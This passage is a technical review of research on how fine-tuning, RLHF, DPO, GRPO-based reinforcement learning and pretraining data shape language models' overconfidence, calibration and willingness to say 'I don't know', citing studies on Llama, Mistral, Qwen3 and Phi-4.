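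They then trained SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. Their tests included the four professional subjects in MMLU (law, medicine, accounting and psychology). The table shows Llama's results on these subjects when it answered without reasoning first. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

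| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.0% | 0.431 | 91% |
| PPO, prompts never ask for confidence | 50.5% | 0.408 | 91% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence, original reward model | 50.1% | 0.495 | Nearly 100% |
| PPO, same prompts, corrected reward model | 50.2% | 0.385 | 89% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model. The corrected one gave a lower ECE in all 24 of Leng and colleagues' comparisons, which covered two models, two ways of prompting and six test sets. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause verbal overconfidence. With the original reward model, Llama got 10.5% of grade-school math problems right when it answered without reasoning. Its ECE was 0.895, exactly the share it got wrong, which is what a model would get if it stated 10 out of 10 confidence on every question.

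But the SFT model already had an average confidence of about 91% on the professional questions and got fewer than half of them right, so most of the overconfidence in this test arose before RLHF. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT, but PPO had lower calibration error (ECE) in 13 of their 24 comparisons. The reward model's bias mattered most when training prompts asked for a confidence score, and they note that reward datasets generally lack such prompts.

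The reward model's preference for high numbers may have generalized from raters' dislike of hedged wording, which *Relying on the Unreliable* found in preference data. The preference may also come from pretraining text, where high scores usually accompany praise. Reward models typically start from an SFT model, so they can inherit such associations. Leng and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

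Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if it states 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it states 0.1. The method lowered Llama's ECE on the professional questions to 0.332, the best of the five versions. However, because the adjustment is linear in s, a model earns the most by stating 1 whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0 otherwise, even when its actual confidence is 0.6.

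Neither method made confidence much more useful for professional questions. AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.60, little better than guessing, so a lawyer would learn little from the model's confidence about which answers to check.

The correction also works with DPO. Leng and colleagues added the confidence terms to the loss and continued training a DPO-tuned Mistral 7B. Its ECE on the professional questions fell from 0.432 to 0.257, a 40% reduction, though they describe it as more than half. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered ECE to 0.365, so the confidence terms account for about three-fifths of the improvement.

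### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

SFT could teach a model to bluff if the training examples contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model factual questions, such as who founded a company, using ten prompts per question and collecting 17 answers to each prompt. They classified a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

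The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after five to ten epochs, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and accuracy on new questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

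Here k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percentage points. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it. The pattern also held for types of question that didn't appear in training, though the effect was smaller.

The copy that did worst had been trained for 50 epochs on only unknown facts. It correctly answered 56% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 98% for a copy trained for as long on well-known facts.

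This shows that SFT can make a model wrong about things it used to know, but not that the model's probabilities rose, because Gekhman and colleagues measured only accuracy. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites more direct evidence about probabilities. After a model learns new facts, it gives the names in the newly learned answers higher probabilities even in unrelated contexts.

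Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a tuned model does when it meets a question it knows nothing about. Their explanation is that the model can't learn a separate answer for each unfamiliar example, so it learns one response that does best over all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

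Here $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example i, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. Suppose the answer is "six years" for 70% of the tuning questions about unfamiliar limitation periods. The model would then learn to assign about 70% probability to "six years" when asked about any unfamiliar limitation period.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B that differed only in the targets for unfamiliar examples. In one experiment on MMLU, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D for one copy and were always B or C for another. As test questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached an even spread over the four options, and the second's approached half on B and half on C.

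They also trained three copies of the model on TriviaQA. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, and it increasingly gave wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly did so on new ones. The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen questions, and it declined at the same rate whether or not it knew the answer. So a model learns to abstain when it should only if the "I don't know" examples are questions it can't answer.

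Professional tuning data rarely meet that condition, because the experts who write the answers seldom check what the model knows. The experiments explain why such training produces guesses instead of "I don't know". They give less support to the idea that this training inflates the model's probabilities, since the copy trained on evenly spread answers became properly unsure of unfamiliar questions.

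Reward models also give unreliable scores to claims they can't assess. Kang and colleagues trained one on text from GPT-3.5, which included true facts unfamiliar to Llama 2, and it gave unfamiliar claims rewards that were much too high. They trained another on Llama 2's own samples, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it gave such claims low rewards. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 by reinforcement learning with each reward model. In the resulting biographies, 53% of claims were true with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For film and book plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

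### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half of the examples were facts unknown to the model and relabeled those examples as "I don't know". Without relabeling, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With it, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Right answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Relabeling also kept longer training from lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered.

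Microsoft used a similar method on a production model. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the company aimed to pack as much information as possible into the model during pretraining, then teach it its limits in post-training. Without that later training, Phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance. When asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible name.

The developers started from trivia questions and ran Phi-4 on each several times to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and an altered version of the question that nobody could answer. The developers then chose the training target by what Phi-4 knew:

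| Phi-4's record on the question | SFT target | DPO pair |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | Correct answer | – |
| Usually wrong | Refusal | – |
| Altered, unanswerable question | Refusal | – |
| Sometimes right | – | Correct answer preferred to refusal |
| Sometimes wrong | – | Refusal preferred to wrong answer |

Refusal and safety examples together made up about 1% of the pairs in Phi-4's first round of DPO and 5% in its second. They were enough to change the model's behavior on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that small models mostly get wrong. Phi-4 left more questions unanswered as post-training went on, and the developers report far fewer invented answers. It still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up name.

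The benchmark score moved the other way. SimpleQA's usual score is the F1, which combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If c is the share of all questions it answers correctly and a is the share it attempts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

Phi-4's developers illustrate the problem with invented figures. A model that always guesses and gets 6% right and 94% wrong scores 6.0%. A model that gets 3% right, gets 3% wrong and refuses 94% scores about 5.7%, although half of its answers are right. Phi-4's actual score was 3.7% after SFT and 3.0% at the end, which means the finished model got at most 3% of the questions right. The base model scored higher than either. A developer who tuned only for this score would have had no reason to teach refusals, and Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about ordinary grading.

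### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* compares SFT with GRPO, the RLVR algorithm, on three Qwen3 models. Both methods used the same 500 training questions. The table shows CommonsenseQA results for the smallest and largest models, with average confidence again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
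|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None added | 67.5% | 0.299 | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 76% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 80.5% | 0.168 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 99% |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using GRPO, left the models much more overconfident than supervised fine-tuning did. But their expected calibration error was lower than the starting model's in all 12 comparisons across models and test sets, because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%. In this experiment, the overconfidence existed before RLVR, which did not remove it. The starting models already wrote out their reasoning, so they had been trained further after pretraining.

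The researchers traced the near-certainty to the reasoning text. They sampled 64 replies to each question from the starting models, and in 95% to nearly 100% of them, the final answer had a probability above 0.99. RLVR can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and almost none of these had a less certain final answer.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question, which led to the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. The final token therefore reflects the reasoning's conclusion, however doubtful the reasoning is. This also fits the LessWrong argument that a model treats its own earlier text as reliable.

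The comparison has a flaw that favors SFT. The SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the researchers changed both the training method and when they measured confidence. Sampling several complete solutions and counting how often they agree would be a fairer test of the GRPO models, given Li and colleagues' results with finished solutions.

To correct the problem, the researchers changed the training target for the final token. After a right answer the target is full probability on that answer, and after a wrong one it is an even split among the options. If the model is right on a share a of similar questions with K options, this target pushes its confidence toward

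$$a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

With four options and 70% accuracy, even the ideal result has 77.5% confidence, which is slightly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, the method lowered the smallest model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.244 to 0.160 with no loss of accuracy, and ECE was lower than with ordinary GRPO in all 12 comparisons.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also make models less likely to decline questions they can't answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems. They trained copies of the same models in the same way, but replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable versions, usually missing a key fact. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary. Training without the unsolvable problems reduced refusals of unanswerable questions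 in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. The table shows refusal rates after each kind of training.

| Model | Unanswerable math, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Unanswerable factual questions, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
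| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The reward explains most of this. Suppose a model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it had an answer. The expected reward is (1 − u)p for answering and u for declining. If every training problem has an answer, declining is never rewarded. If one in ten has no answer and the model can't tell which, declining has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 11%.

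In one example, the question asked which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive integers but didn't say where the list began. The model with ordinary training assumed the list had 18 numbers and gave a definite answer. A legal adviser makes the same mistake by assuming, without being told, that a client signed the inventory.

Three of the four models regained the ability to decline to answer, but their accuracy on grade-school math fell by two to five points. The high refusal rates on factual questions are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues tested only unanswerable ones, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. Their reward also trains a model more to notice missing information than to doubt its own knowledge.

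### Rewards that depend on confidence

The training objective can also reward calibrated confidence directly. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a model with probability p of being right scores 5p − 3 on average by answering. In one version, "I don't know" also scored −3. Answering was never worse than that on average, so the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. In another version, "I don't know" scored 0, so answering was better on average only when p was above 60%, and the model learned to abstain.

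These rewards teach a model when to answer but not what number to state. For that, the reward has to be highest when the stated confidence is correct, as it is with the squared error used in the Brier score. If the stated confidence is c and the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

$$-\bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr]$$

which is highest at c = p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets −0.24 by stating 0.6 and −0.36 by stating 0.95. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that used reinforcement learning to align stated confidence with accuracy. Ordinary RLVR has no such term, so a model loses nothing by claiming certainty when it is wrong.

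### Changing the pretraining text

Testing the pretraining explanation requires the same kind of experiment. Researchers could rewrite professional text with more hedges, filter out exam keys, or add question-answer pairs that include "I don't know". They would then train a model on each version of the data, give every model the same chat tuning, and compare the models' confidence before and after tuning.

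Experiments that change one stage of training seem to be rare, and cost is a likely reason. Microsoft chose the pretraining mixture for Phi-4 by running short trials of a trillion tokens each on models of about 7 billion parameters. Phi-4's supervised fine-tuning used about 8 billion tokens in total, so each trial took about 125 times as much data.

Microsoft's trials changed the pretraining text but measured accuracy, not confidence. In one, the developers trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text, much of it written by other models. It scored higher than the earlier Phi-3 model of similar size on most tests but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, and the developers also saw more hallucinations in models trained this way. When half of the text consisted of rewritten web pages, the gap on TriviaQA was 7.7 points. Removing ordinary web text seems to have left the model with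 fewer facts and more occasions to guess, without making it more careful. The Phi-3 model also differed in other ways, so the training text may not explain the whole gap.

The developers also found that the gap between their final mixture and mixtures with more synthetic text mostly closed during post-training. An experiment that tests only the base model could therefore overstate how much pretraining text affects a finished chatbot.

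The closest existing test that measured confidence is Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu's RoBERTa experiment, but it is weak evidence about chatbots because RoBERTa only classifies text. A new test wouldn't need a very large model, at least for measuring probabilities, because Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models with a billion parameters or fewer.

The rewriting would have to add hedges where the model is likely to be wrong. Kang and colleagues trained one copy of their model to answer "I don't know" to random questions, and it declined questions whether or not it could answer them correctly. A model trained on randomly hedged textbooks would probably hedge just as indiscriminately. Placing the hedges well is difficult because researchers would have to decide where they belong before the model exists. They could train a first model, find the subjects on which it is often wrong,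 and add hedges on those subjects to the second model's training text, but that means pretraining twice.

### Remedies and causes

A problem that post-training fixes may have started in pretraining. Microsoft added refusals to Phi-4 in post-training, but according to the company, pretraining hadn't taught the model its limits, so at least part of the problem came from pretraining.

Leng and colleagues' results have the same limitation. With the corrected reward model, ECE on the professional questions fell below the SFT model's for both Llama and Mistral with both prompting methods. The corrected reward model must therefore have reduced overconfidence that existed before RLHF. It did so by adding a preference for low confidence on bad answers, as well as by removing the bias toward high confidence.

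Researchers can test whether a factor causes a problem by adding it to a model that doesn't have the problem, or by removing it and changing nothing else. Gekhman and colleagues added a factor when they varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data, and they found that accuracy fell in proportion to the number of those facts the model learned. Huang and colleagues came close to removing a single factor when they capped DPO's margin.

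The same caution would apply if pretraining on hedged text produced a more careful chatbot. The result would show that developers can reduce overconfidence by changing the pretraining text, but the original text might not have caused overconfidence without the fine-tuning that followed.
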